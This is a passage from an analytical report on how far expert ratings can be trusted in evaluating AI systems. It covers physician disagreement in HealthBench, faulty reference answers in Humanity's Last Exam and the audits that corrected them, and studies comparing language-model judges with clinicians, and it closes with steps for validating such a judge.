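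The case for expert ratings is that individual decisions in primary care are hard to judge by their outcomes. Most patients recover whatever the clinician does, and the harm from untreated high blood pressure may take years to appear. What patients do next can also be misleading. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients probably went elsewhere for a drug that the officer had rightly refused. Measuring outcomes still takes expert judgement, as the trial's physicians had to decide which events counted as treatment failures.

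The main obstacle is sample size. The trial was sized to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. If the tool prevented 7.2 treatment errors per 100 visits, as in the 2025 study, and one in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, the failure rate would fall from 2% to about 1.86%. A trial would need about 143,000 patients in each group to detect that reliably, and more after allowing for similarities among patients of the same officer. The true share of errors that lead to failure is unknown, but Agweyu and colleagues also report that a trial able to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths would need more than 100,000 patients.

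The right measure therefore depends on the claim. Blinded ratings are enough to show that a tool helps clinical officers avoid errors whose harm is well established, such as an unsafe prescription for a newborn, but not that it makes patients healthier. Nobody has yet shown that AI Consult improves patients' health.

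## Physicians who disagree and exam answers that are wrong

The AI Consult studies relied on physicians' ratings to judge whether decisions were good, but two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Many tests in law and medicine also depend on an expert's verdict or on an answer an expert recorded earlier. Researchers have checked how far such standards can be trusted in two large cases, the grades that physicians gave to chatbot answers in HealthBench and an exam for AI systems that nearly a thousand specialists helped write.

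### How often physicians split over the same answer

To check HealthBench's model judge, OpenAI had physicians decide whether answers met the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements of "met" or "not met" on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

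About 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, so a split is usually one against one, and the data don't show which physician was right. But if every case has a single right verdict, one of the two must be wrong in each split. The average physician would then be wrong on at least 11% of cases, and more if both sometimes made the same mistake.

The criteria probably reduced disagreement. The data cover only the 34 behaviours that physicians had strongly agreed a good answer should show, so the graders had to decide only whether an answer showed the behaviour, not whether it mattered. Physicians who each applied their own standard of a good answer would presumably disagree more often.

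The same figures give an estimate of Cohen's kappa. Physicians chose "met" in 77.0% of their judgements. Two physicians who did so at random would agree on 0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23 of the cases, or 64.6%. The real physicians agreed on 77.5%:

κ ≈ (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

This approximation treats every case as having two graders and every physician as equally lenient. It also pools the 34 criteria, which inflates kappa. If nearly all answers meet one criterion and many fail another, two physicians who know only those rates will agree more often than the chance rate in the formula. Even so, 0.36 is higher than the 0.22 to 0.29 for the panel that rated Penda's visits.

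Physicians also disagree in ordinary practice, according to studies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite. Pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% for atypia, a borderline finding of abnormal cells. In field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, kappa ranged from below 0.20 to 0.79 across 23 diagnoses and was 0.28 for major depression. Radiologists' readings differ in roughly 30–40% of cases. These rates aren't directly comparable with HealthBench's, because pathologists choose among several diagnoses and the HealthBench graders had only two options. But they make it hard to attribute the graders' disagreement to their unfamiliarity with chatbots.

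Agreement has been higher on other medical tests with rubrics. The usual measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Test | Macro F1 between physicians |
| --- | --- |
| HealthBench, as calculated in *MeditronFO* (2026) | 0.672 |
| *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench | 0.756 |
| *LiveMedBench* (2026), which generates its criteria automatically | 0.89 |

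In the Japanese test, two physicians graded 911 criteria, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.51. How specific the criteria are may explain some of these differences. HealthBench's 34 criteria are general enough to apply to thousands of conversations, while a criterion written for one patient can name the drug or symptom that matters. But within HealthBench, the wording features that Borgohain and Mariathas tested, together with answer length, explained only about 1% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

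### Strict graders explain very little

A natural suspicion is that some physicians are strict and others lenient. To test it, Borgohain and Mariathas estimated how much of the variation in verdicts goes with the person grading and how much with the criterion:

| Source of variation | Share | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians say "met" more often than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
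| Everything else | 81.8% | The particular answer, how a particular physician read it, and chance |

How strict individual physicians are has little effect on how often they disagree. Seven physicians stood out from the rest, but excluding their votes lowered the share of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the whole 81.8% as noise in physicians' judgement, which seems too pessimistic. Some answers really are better than others, and the 81.8% includes the variation that results when both physicians notice. A kappa of 0.36 means, roughly, that two physicians share 36% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion accounts for about 16 of those 36 points, leaving about 20 for answers that both found better or worse than usual. By this rough estimate, disagreement makes up about 60 of the 82 points.

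If a team could predict which cases physicians would disagree on, it could send only those to a second expert. Nothing the researchers tried predicted this well. The criterion explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. Physicians disagreed on 20.8% of family medicine cases and 24.1% of emergency medicine cases, but no two of the 26 specialties differed reliably once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. A program given a numerical summary of the conversation, answer and criterion predicted disagreement no better than guessing.

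### Borderline answers and missing context

Physicians mostly agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. They split on only 1.9% of cases in the group where more than 94% of verdicts were "met", compared with 38.5% in the group where fewer than half were. The second group mixes bad answers with borderline ones, so the figures are clearer evidence of agreement on good answers than on bad ones.

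Part of the pattern follows from arithmetic, because an answer can have a middling pass rate only if some verdicts were negative. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore repeated the analysis with a measure of quality that left out the case in question. The pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test, compared grading by 90 physicians, most of them residents, with grading by a more senior group of 45. The two groups generally agreed well, but they agreed less on answers that were broadly plausible and left something important implicit, such as when to go to hospital or which medicines to avoid. Graders may differ on whether to give credit for what an answer only implies.

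Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians had separately labelled some of HealthBench's conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved, and 8,526 of the graded cases came from these conversations:

| Kind of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share that split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some that more information could resolve | 3,420 | 28.0% |

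The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when context was missing or the wording was ambiguous as when there was no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference.

Suppose a patient asks which painkiller to take for a sore back, and the chatbot suggests diclofenac "unless you take other medicines". Two physicians judge whether the chatbot sought the information it needed. One accepts the warning, but the other, thinking of patients on methotrexate, wants the chatbot to ask. Physicians disagreed most often on criteria about seeking context (30.0%), compared with 19.2% for criteria about expressing the right degree of uncertainty.

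Real uncertainty didn't divide the physicians, probably because they were grading answers rather than choosing treatments. Two physicians can agree that the evidence on a treatment is unsettled, and that a good answer should make that clear, even if they would treat the patient differently.

The labels still explain only 3.4% of the variation in splits. Some of the rest may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves, but nobody graded the same case twice, so the researchers couldn't measure this. It could be large. They cite a breast biopsy study in which pathologists who saw the same atypia slides again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

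### An exam that selected for wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of 2,500 very difficult questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised it. They describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes by supplying questions with short answers and worked solutions. HLE checks a model's answers against these reference answers, so when a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

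For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the organisers first tested each question on several leading AI models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers with a graduate degree in the field then gave each question one to three reviews and helped its author improve it. In a final round, organisers and reviewers chose which questions to include. Reviewers were asked to spend three to five minutes on a question and were not required to check the answer in full.

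The first step makes this light checking risky. A model fails a question when its answer differs from the contributor's, which also happens when the model is right and the contributor is wrong. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong stored answers. If the models solve 85% of the 950 sound questions, about 142 of those survive. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones survive too, since a model would have to make the contributor's mistake to be marked correct. Faulty questions therefore rise from 5% of the submissions to 26% of the survivors. The example's survival rate of about 19% is close to the real ratio of 13,000 questions to 70,000 attempts. Reviewers of such a pool need to check the answers much more closely than they would in an ordinary exam.

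### The audit and the organisers' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for scientific research, published a check of HLE's chemistry and biology questions, done with its own literature-searching agent and independent experts. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% of the questions had answers that were incorrect or misleading when judged against published research. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that, for the 321 text-only questions in these subjects, peer-reviewed papers contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on interpretation.

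An answer that published papers contradict is probably, but not certainly, wrong. HLE accepted questions based on unpublished research, and a contributor may know something that hasn't been published. The agent could also have missed or misread a relevant paper.

The organisers responded by revising their paper. Phan and colleagues put "expert disagreement" at 15.4% for the whole public test. A new review of a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, with several experts per question, found about 18%. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between FutureHouse's 29% and the organisers' 18% could therefore come from the rule for counting objections.

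The organisers have a good reason to prefer several reviewers, because on questions this specialised one expert may not know the paper that settles the matter. But the term "expert disagreement" is generous, because it covers wrong answers as well as questions on which specialists reasonably differ. The 18% figure doesn't show how many there are of each.

### Corrected versions of the exam

FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that it had checked, called HLE Bio/Chem Gold. The organisers started HLE-Rolling, a version they update in response to corrections. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is the most extensive revision. Outside experts separately judged the question, the answer and the worked solution for all 2,500 items. AI models also attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's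 own experts made the decision on each item. Two teams of experts then independently proposed repairs to the faulty items, and a further expert review settled the final version.

They found 668 items sound as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the faults were in the worked solutions, which don't affect a model's score, so these counts don't mean that nearly three-quarters of the exam was wrong.

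The score changes give a better idea of how many faults mattered. On text-only questions where the team had changed the question or answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 percentage points, from 14.4% to 52.5%. On all the text-only questions, it rose by 9.95 points. If the revision didn't affect scores on the other questions, the changed ones must make up about 26% of the total (9.95 / 38.0). The same calculation gives about 26% for five of the seven models in the team's main table.

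| Source | Questions | What counts as a problem | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FutureHouse, reported by The Decoder | Chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | about 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Whole public test | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree after several reviews | about 18% |
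| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All text-only questions | Team changed the question or answer | about 26% (calculated) |

The Alibaba team's revision also calls for some caution. The team could send a question back to the experts when strong models repeatedly failed it, and models suggested some of the repairs. Zhai and colleagues write that experts made every final decision and treated the models' answers only as supporting evidence. Still, this procedure is more likely to find errors that lost models points than errors that gave them points, which would exaggerate the rise in scores. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, which are among those it tested.

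Wrong stored answers matter more as models improve. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores about 80%. In July 2026 the leading model on one public ranking scored 53.3%, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. At that error rate, wrong stored answers could account for up to 20 of the 47 points it missed.

### Telling error from a bad question or a fair difference of opinion

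When two experts give different verdicts, one of them may have made a mistake, the question may be badly posed, or both may hold a defensible view. All three look the same in a table of agreement rates. When maintainers rejected patches that their own projects had merged, for example, any of these could have been the reason. The difference appears when the experts see each other's reasons and get any information they lacked. Two pharmacists reviewing methotrexate for arthritis could disagree in each way:

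| Cause | The disagreement | What happens next | What it calls for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert error | One passes a daily dose | Shown the guidance, that pharmacist withdraws the verdict | Correction |
| Badly posed question | The record omits kidney function, and each assumes something different | Given the test results, they agree | More context |
| Reasonable disagreement | Both know the kidneys are somewhat weak; one would lower the dose, the other would change the drug | They understand each other and still differ | A report of how opinion divides |

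The Alibaba team's corrections include examples of the first two. In one medical question, a patient had a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The stored answer placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The team changed this to the midbrain, where the nerve originates. In a chemistry question, the contributor's molecular masses could not add up, so no answer fitted and the team had to repair the question itself.

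A third example is harder to classify. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by letting a second, usually smaller, model draft text that the main model accepts or rejects. The question asked what share of the draft the main model should accept if the two models are identical. The contributor's answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics processors round numbers differently during drafting and checking. The team changed the answer to exactly 1 and classified the original as an error. The team is right in theory, but an engineer who ran the test might well see the contributor's result. Adding "in theory" or "in practice" to the question would have settled which answer was correct, so this looks more like a badly posed question than a mistake.

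Extra graders help reduce plain errors. If HealthBench's splits all came from independent slips, a split rate of 22.5% would mean each physician was wrong about 13% of the time (2 × 0.13 × 0.87 ≈ 0.225). A majority of three such physicians would be wrong less than 5% of the time. But extra graders can't supply a fact missing from the record, and if a criterion is ambiguous, their vote only shows which reading is more popular.

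Physicians split on about 19% of HealthBench's labelled cases, and more context would help with only some of these. If complete information lowered the rate of splits in cases with missing context to the rate in the other cases, physicians would still split on about 13% overall. Some conversations omit details on purpose to test whether the chatbot asks for them. Adding those details to the conversation would ruin the test, so the graders need the context instead, such as a note that a good answer must ask about other medicines before it recommends a painkiller.

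Where informed experts still differ, forcing a consensus discards information. If three of five physicians would accept an answer, reporting "three of five" is more useful than reporting "acceptable". Borgohain and Mariathas suggest scoring models separately on cases where physicians agree and cases where they don't, to distinguish a model that is wrong from one that sided with a minority of physicians. Separating these cases takes more than the usual two graders, because a one–one split could come from a profession that is evenly divided or from one in which 95% of physicians agree and one grader was among the other 5%.

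The 689 uncertain items in HLE-Verified are a step in this direction, since Zhai and colleagues published them with notes on the source of the uncertainty and the expertise needed to resolve it. However, they include both real disputes and questions the team lacked the knowledge to judge. The team repaired items only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Among the items that failed the first check, reviewers marked roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in engineering and the humanities as uncertain. A specialist in those fields might settle many of them quickly.

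## Language models as substitutes for expert graders

Physicians disagreed with one another on more than a fifth of HealthBench's cases, so no model judge could agree with every physician. A fairer test is whether the judge agrees with experts as often as experts agree with one another on the same items. An agreement rate that is good in one study can therefore be poor in another where the experts agree more often.

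### Two judges that agreed with experts 68% of the time

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of AI answers to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 made the same comparisons. When told to act as an expert, it agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. Both rates were lower than the experts' agreement with one another, which was 75% among dietitians and 72% among psychologists.

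The shortfall is about two questions out of 25, which is thin evidence by itself. The written explanations are more informative. GPT-4 tended to equate clarity with detail, while the experts often preferred a short answer that a client could absorb. One psychologist called an answer "harmful, bad" because it gave someone a likely diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

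The second judge, GPT-5.5, compared research reports that an AI system had written about its own experiments. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI. Each person read one pair of reports without knowing which method produced each report, and five people judged each of the ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

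By siding with the majority, a judge can agree with individual experts more often than the 58% rate at which they agree with each other. If four of five experts prefer report A, two experts picked at random agree 60% of the time, but a judge that picks A agrees with 80% of them. In this comparison, a judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with individual experts between 72% and 78% of the time. GPT-5.5 sided with the majority on eight of the ten pairs and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time. With only ten pairs, though, the margin of error on that 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' own rate.

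OpenAI's GDPval (2025) applies blind comparison to a much wider range of work. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or an engineering design. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's product with a human expert's without knowing which was which. OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the professionals themselves. OpenAI considered the grader too unreliable to replace them.

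At GDPval's launch in September 2025, the best model's work was as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December, and several generations of models have followed. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis runs a version in which a model judges the comparisons, so some current GDPval rankings depend on a model's judgment.

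### Finding what an answer leaves out

A patient can't tell when an answer has omitted a dangerous drug interaction, so a language model judge that reliably caught omissions would be valuable. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three judges on this task at Johns Hopkins University, using two datasets. The first contained 540 answers to questions on prenatal care and young adults' mental health, with clinicians' notes on what each answer omitted and how harmful the omission could be. The second contained 1,281 conversations from HealthBench.

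They measured the judges by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen complete answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5, and one that always ranks the complete answer higher gets 1. Unlike an agreement rate, AUC doesn't depend on where the team sets the pass mark.

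The judges' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on the first set and from 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. Even the best judge, GPT-5 Mini with a five-point rubric, ranked about one in three pairs of answers in the wrong order. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, which is no better than picking answers to read at random.

The judges looked much better on other measures. Given examples of graded answers, GPT-5 Mini reached an F1 score of 0.83 for spotting incomplete HealthBench answers. But a judge that called every answer incomplete would have scored 0.87, because 77% of the answers counted as incomplete.

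Even when the judges reached the right verdict, their reasons often differed from the clinicians'. Where judge and clinician both called an answer incomplete, they pointed to the same omission in 24.6% of cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in another 45.2% and did not overlap in 30.2%. For example, a clinician faulted advice on lifting weights in pregnancy for not warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge faulted it for not listing symptoms and conditions that should make someone stop. Fixing only what the judge flagged would not have addressed the clinician's objection.

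The study tested weaker judges than those now available. Two of the three, Llama 3.3-70B and OpenBioLLM-70B, are older open models, and GPT-5 Mini is the small version of a 2025 model. The 24.6% figure pools all three. The study also used GPT-5 Mini to determine whether two reasons matched, and the main results don't show how often two clinicians would have named the same omission. For HealthBench, the "clinician" verdicts came from GPT-4.1, which checked physician-approved criteria against a stored ideal answer. The judges did worst on the first set, the only one that compares them directly with clinicians' verdicts.

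*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to eye patients' questions, also suggests that model judges are particularly weak at assessing omissions. A senior ophthalmologist, a trainee and a model judge rated 640 answers, and the model was a good substitute for a doctor on accuracy but not on completeness. On accuracy, its kappa was 0.79 with the ophthalmologist and 0.75 with the trainee, higher than the 0.66 between the two doctors. On completeness, its kappa was only 0.44 with the ophthalmologist and 0.47 with the trainee, compared with 0.57 between the doctors.

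### Approving a wrong diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis should be easier for a language model judge to catch than an omission, especially when the judge is given the correct diagnosis. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) collected 142 AI outputs on rare diseases, each of which medical experts had scored at 0.25 or lower out of 1. They gave each judge the case, the rubric, the output and the correct diagnosis, and counted how often it scored the output at 0.75 or higher.

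| Judge | Failures with a valid score | Approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 142 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 100% |

The judges gave full marks to one output whose reasoning included signs of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the stomach's exit, but whose final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage further along. Ajmal M. and colleagues attribute the judges' mistakes to fluent writing, which makes errors harder for both judges and readers to notice. HuatuoGPT-o1, the only judge trained specifically for medicine, approved every failed output it scored.

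All four judges are small models, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. The results are a good reason to test a small model before using it as a judge, but they are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. The expert panel was also small, with two physicians and two senior interns.

Stronger models did far better as judges on a similar task. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) used real cases from public hospitals in South Africa. Panels of two specialists agreed on a diagnosis for each of 300 cases. They then scored 330 diagnoses by AI models and hospital doctors by comparing them with their own, and the scoring included the risk to the patient. A jury of three models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) scored the same diagnoses, using the panel's diagnosis and reasoning as the reference. A second set of specialist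 panels rescored 30 of the diagnoses using the same information the jury had.

Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when the first panel considered a diagnosis dangerous and another grader rated its safety at least three points higher on a five-point scale. The jury made such errors in 4.2% of the dangerous cases (apparently 4 of 95) and the second panels in 16.7% (apparently 2 of 12). With only 12 cases, the second panels' true rate could be from about 2% to 48%, so the jury's advantage is likely but its size is very uncertain.

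Some of the models' apparent errors had other causes. In one case, the first panel marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, although the diagnosis included it. In another, the panel based its concern on the patient's young age, information the jury didn't have.

### The Rwandan comparison

Strong models can still fail as judges when they aren't given the right answer. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used questions from Rwandan community health workers, with answers from five models and from local clinicians. Six Rwandan general practitioners and five model judges scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus and understanding of the local context. The model judges also saw four examples of human scores.

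A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best single model, meeting this standard on four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 graded too harshly on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded too leniently on eight. A jury that weighted all five models equally met the standard on only one criterion, but a jury with weights fitted to the clinicians' scores met it on five.

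Agreement on individual answers was also low. The average kappa was 0.22 between a model and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two models. The clinicians' figure may even be inflated, because pairs discussed their scores and settled any difference of more than one point before the researchers compared the scores.

The judges did worst on demographic bias, meaning bias based on traits such as age, sex or ethnicity. Nearly every judge gave nearly every answer a perfect score, although the local clinicians saw problems in some. Because nearly all the judges made the same mistake, combining their scores in a jury could not correct it.

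The clinicians were strongly biased towards answers by other clinicians, more so than any model was towards answers from its own family. They also slightly preferred longer answers, as GPT-5 did, while Claude and Gemini preferred them much more. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show whether the clinicians or the models were right when they differed, and add that a prompt containing Rwandan guidelines might narrow the gap.

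### Where judges match clinicians

HealthBench's model grader has a much narrower task, checking one criterion at a time. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians' verdicts about as well as physicians agreed with one another, and better than the average physician did in five of the test's seven themes. Williams and colleagues think their own results may differ because their rubric uses scores for broad qualities, while HealthBench's uses yes-or-no verdicts on specific points.

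*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrow task. Ten physicians and nine models judged short answers to exam-style questions, with a reference answer to guide them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, very close to the 0.709 for a single physician compared with the consensus of the others.

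Clear categories seem to help even older models agree with experts. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, GPT-4o graded how chatbots handled signs of suicide risk. Its chance-corrected agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, compared with about 0.77 between clinicians. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* had physicians and a model sort answers to surgical patients' questions into the same four categories. The model and the physicians agreed on 93.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.85.

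The best-known result in favour of model judges is weaker than it looks. *MedHELM* (2025), a large set of medical tests, uses a jury of models to score answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. It measures agreement by intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between the answers rather than between the graders. The correlation was 0.47 between the jury and clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians.

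Both figures are low. *MedHELM* uses a version of the measure that describes the average of two sets of scores. For individual sets, 0.47 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.31, and 0.43 to about 0.27. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely an answer's wording resembles a reference text, reached 0.44, so it also exceeded the clinicians' 0.43, although it involves no medical judgement.

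The comparison also favours the jury. Its figure compares the jury's average score with the clinicians' average, whereas the clinicians' figure compares individuals. Averages are steadier because some of the graders' random errors cancel out. The researchers also rescaled each grader's scores to remove differences in strictness, so a jury that passed far too many answers could still do well.

### Why the results differ

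The results fit together better once they include what the experts gave the judge to work with:

| Study | What guided the judge | Judge with experts | Experts with one another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Szymanski and colleagues, dietitians | A question about which answer is better | 68% | 75% |
| Williams and colleagues | Eleven broad criteria and four scored examples | kappa 0.22 | kappa 0.32 |
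| *MedHELM* | Three broad criteria | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Artiles and colleagues | The same criteria as the experts | 68% | 58% |
| Philipp and colleagues | A reference answer and a rubric | kappa 0.694 | kappa 0.709 |

A judge given a reference answer or a specific criterion only has to recognise whether the answer contains something, without deciding what it ought to contain. In the Johns Hopkins study, the judges' AUC was 0.85 to 0.93 when they used HealthBench's ready-made criteria, but 0.50 or 0.51 when they had to write their own checklists for the other set of questions. DeLucia and colleagues rightly exclude the first result from their findings, because GPT-4.1 had produced the "clinician" verdicts from the same criteria. The result still shows that models apply a given checklist consistently, which makes the quality of the checklist more important.

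Language model judges also exceed the agreement between experts most easily where that agreement is low, as it was in the comparison of research reports and in *MedHELM*. When either study reports "better than human agreement", it is safer to conclude that no individual verdict is reliable, whether from a model or an expert, though a team might take the phrase to mean that the judge is reliable.

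A model judge given the correct diagnosis can compare it with the answer, and the South African jury did this well. It can't check for omissions the same way unless someone has written down what the answer should include. Williams and colleagues found that their judges penalized irrelevant material less than missing information, but that doesn't mean the judges caught the most important omissions. In the Johns Hopkins study, the model judges often flagged omissions that the clinician considered harmless.

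A judge can be wrong about many individual answers and still rank systems correctly. The South African jury gave the same score as the first panel in only 20% to 32% of cases, depending on what it was scoring, and was usually stricter. Yet it put about 25 of the 28 pairs among eight diagnosing systems in the same order as the panels. Being equally strict with every system doesn't change the ranking, and random errors largely cancel out over many cases. A preference for long answers doesn't cancel out, because some systems consistently write more than others.

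Experts' scores can be used to correct a consistent bias. Rouillard and colleagues used isotonic regression, which converts each judge's scores into the best-fitting expert scores without reversing their order. After this adjustment, the jury matched or beat the second panels on all the study's measures for the 30 shared cases. But the adjustment had fitted the jury to the first panels' scoring habits, and the second panels' scores had no such adjustment.

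Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, got a larger improvement by using about 3,000 judgements from researchers who compared literature reviews. With existing judging methods, the models' ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.47 with the researchers' ranking. Calibrating a judge on the researchers' choices raised the correlation to about 0.79, comparable to the consistency between experts. Existing judges had been especially bad at assessing how well a review organised its field and whether it suggested useful research. The improved judge saves expert time, but it depends on the thousands of comparisons that experts had already made.

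In a forced choice between two reports, guessing gives 50% agreement. Correcting for this turns the research judge's 68% agreement into a kappa of about 0.36 and the experts' 58% into about 0.16. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found that the correction lowered agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points on one popular benchmark.

Leaving out disputed cases raises measured agreement. In *MeditronFO*, the best judge agreed with clinicians on 76.4% of 576 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.58. When the team dropped ties, these figures rose to 86.1% and 0.72. Both results include only comparisons on which the clinicians were unanimous, and the judge would probably do worse on the rest.

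### How to validate a judge

A team that wants to use a model judge has to test it on the job it will do. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* warns that agreement with experts can vary with the task, the model, the prompt and the criteria. Even a change of language can matter. In Rwanda, the medical model MedGemma became more lenient and less accurate when it graded answers in Kinyarwanda instead of English. The studies suggest a procedure:

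1. Collect outputs like those the judge will grade, in the same language and from the same kinds of system.
2. Have at least two experts grade each output, and keep the verdicts they gave before any discussion.
3. Make the same comparison for people and for the judge. In the German study, two individual physicians had an average kappa of 0.61, but one physician against the consensus of the others had 0.71. The judge's 0.69 looks better than human beside the first figure and slightly worse beside the second, which is the right one.
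4. Correct for chance, and report each criterion separately, as well as good and bad outputs. An average over all criteria would have hidden the Rwandan judges' failure to see demographic bias.
5. Include plenty of outputs that experts have already failed. If the judge catches all of 60 such outputs, the team can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 20. With only 12, the same result is compatible with missing more than one in five.
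6. Test for biases that have nothing to do with quality, by swapping the order of two answers or adding harmless padding to one.
7. Repeat the test whenever the judge's model or instructions change.

Checking that a judge is consistent cannot replace this procedure. Norman and colleagues found that two commercially used judges gave nearly the same verdicts when they graded the same material again, yet strongly favoured an answer because of its position. Rerunning those judges would not have revealed this bias.

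Studies disagree about whether model judges favour their own answers. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models rated their own answers more generously than models from other families did. Rouillard and colleagues found no clear sign of this in their jury. Since neither result can be assumed to carry over, it is safer to test for favouritism or to choose a judge from a different developer than the model being graded.

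### When a case goes back to an expert

The most direct way to choose which outputs experts still read is to use the judge's scores. The South African researchers compared AI diagnoses with those the hospital doctors had recorded, and sent cases to the specialists when every AI diagnosis scored badly. A bad score could mean that either the AI models or the hospital record was wrong. The specialists disagreed with the hospital's diagnosis in 137 of the 300 cases they reviewed, and were more likely to disagree when the jury's safety score was lower. The scores therefore helped to direct their time towards doubtful records.

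Disagreement among several judges is another possible signal, but judges can agree and still be wrong. Of the eight severe errors made by at least one member of the South African jury, five were shared by a majority. The Rwandan judges also agreed with one another much more than with the clinicians. A rule that sends only split verdicts to an expert would miss their shared errors.

Model judges also seldom abstain, even when their instructions allow it. In the German study, physicians could decline to judge an answer outside their expertise, and did so more often when they found the question hard. Seven of the nine models declined in no more than 0.51% of cases, and two of the strongest never declined. A team therefore can't assume that a model judge will abstain when a question exceeds its knowledge.

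People should therefore grade some criteria regardless of the judge's verdict. Based on the Rwandan results, these would include demographic bias, because the judges gave nearly every answer full marks on it. Experts should also keep reading a random sample of the outputs the judge passes, as the pharmacist did in the invented example.

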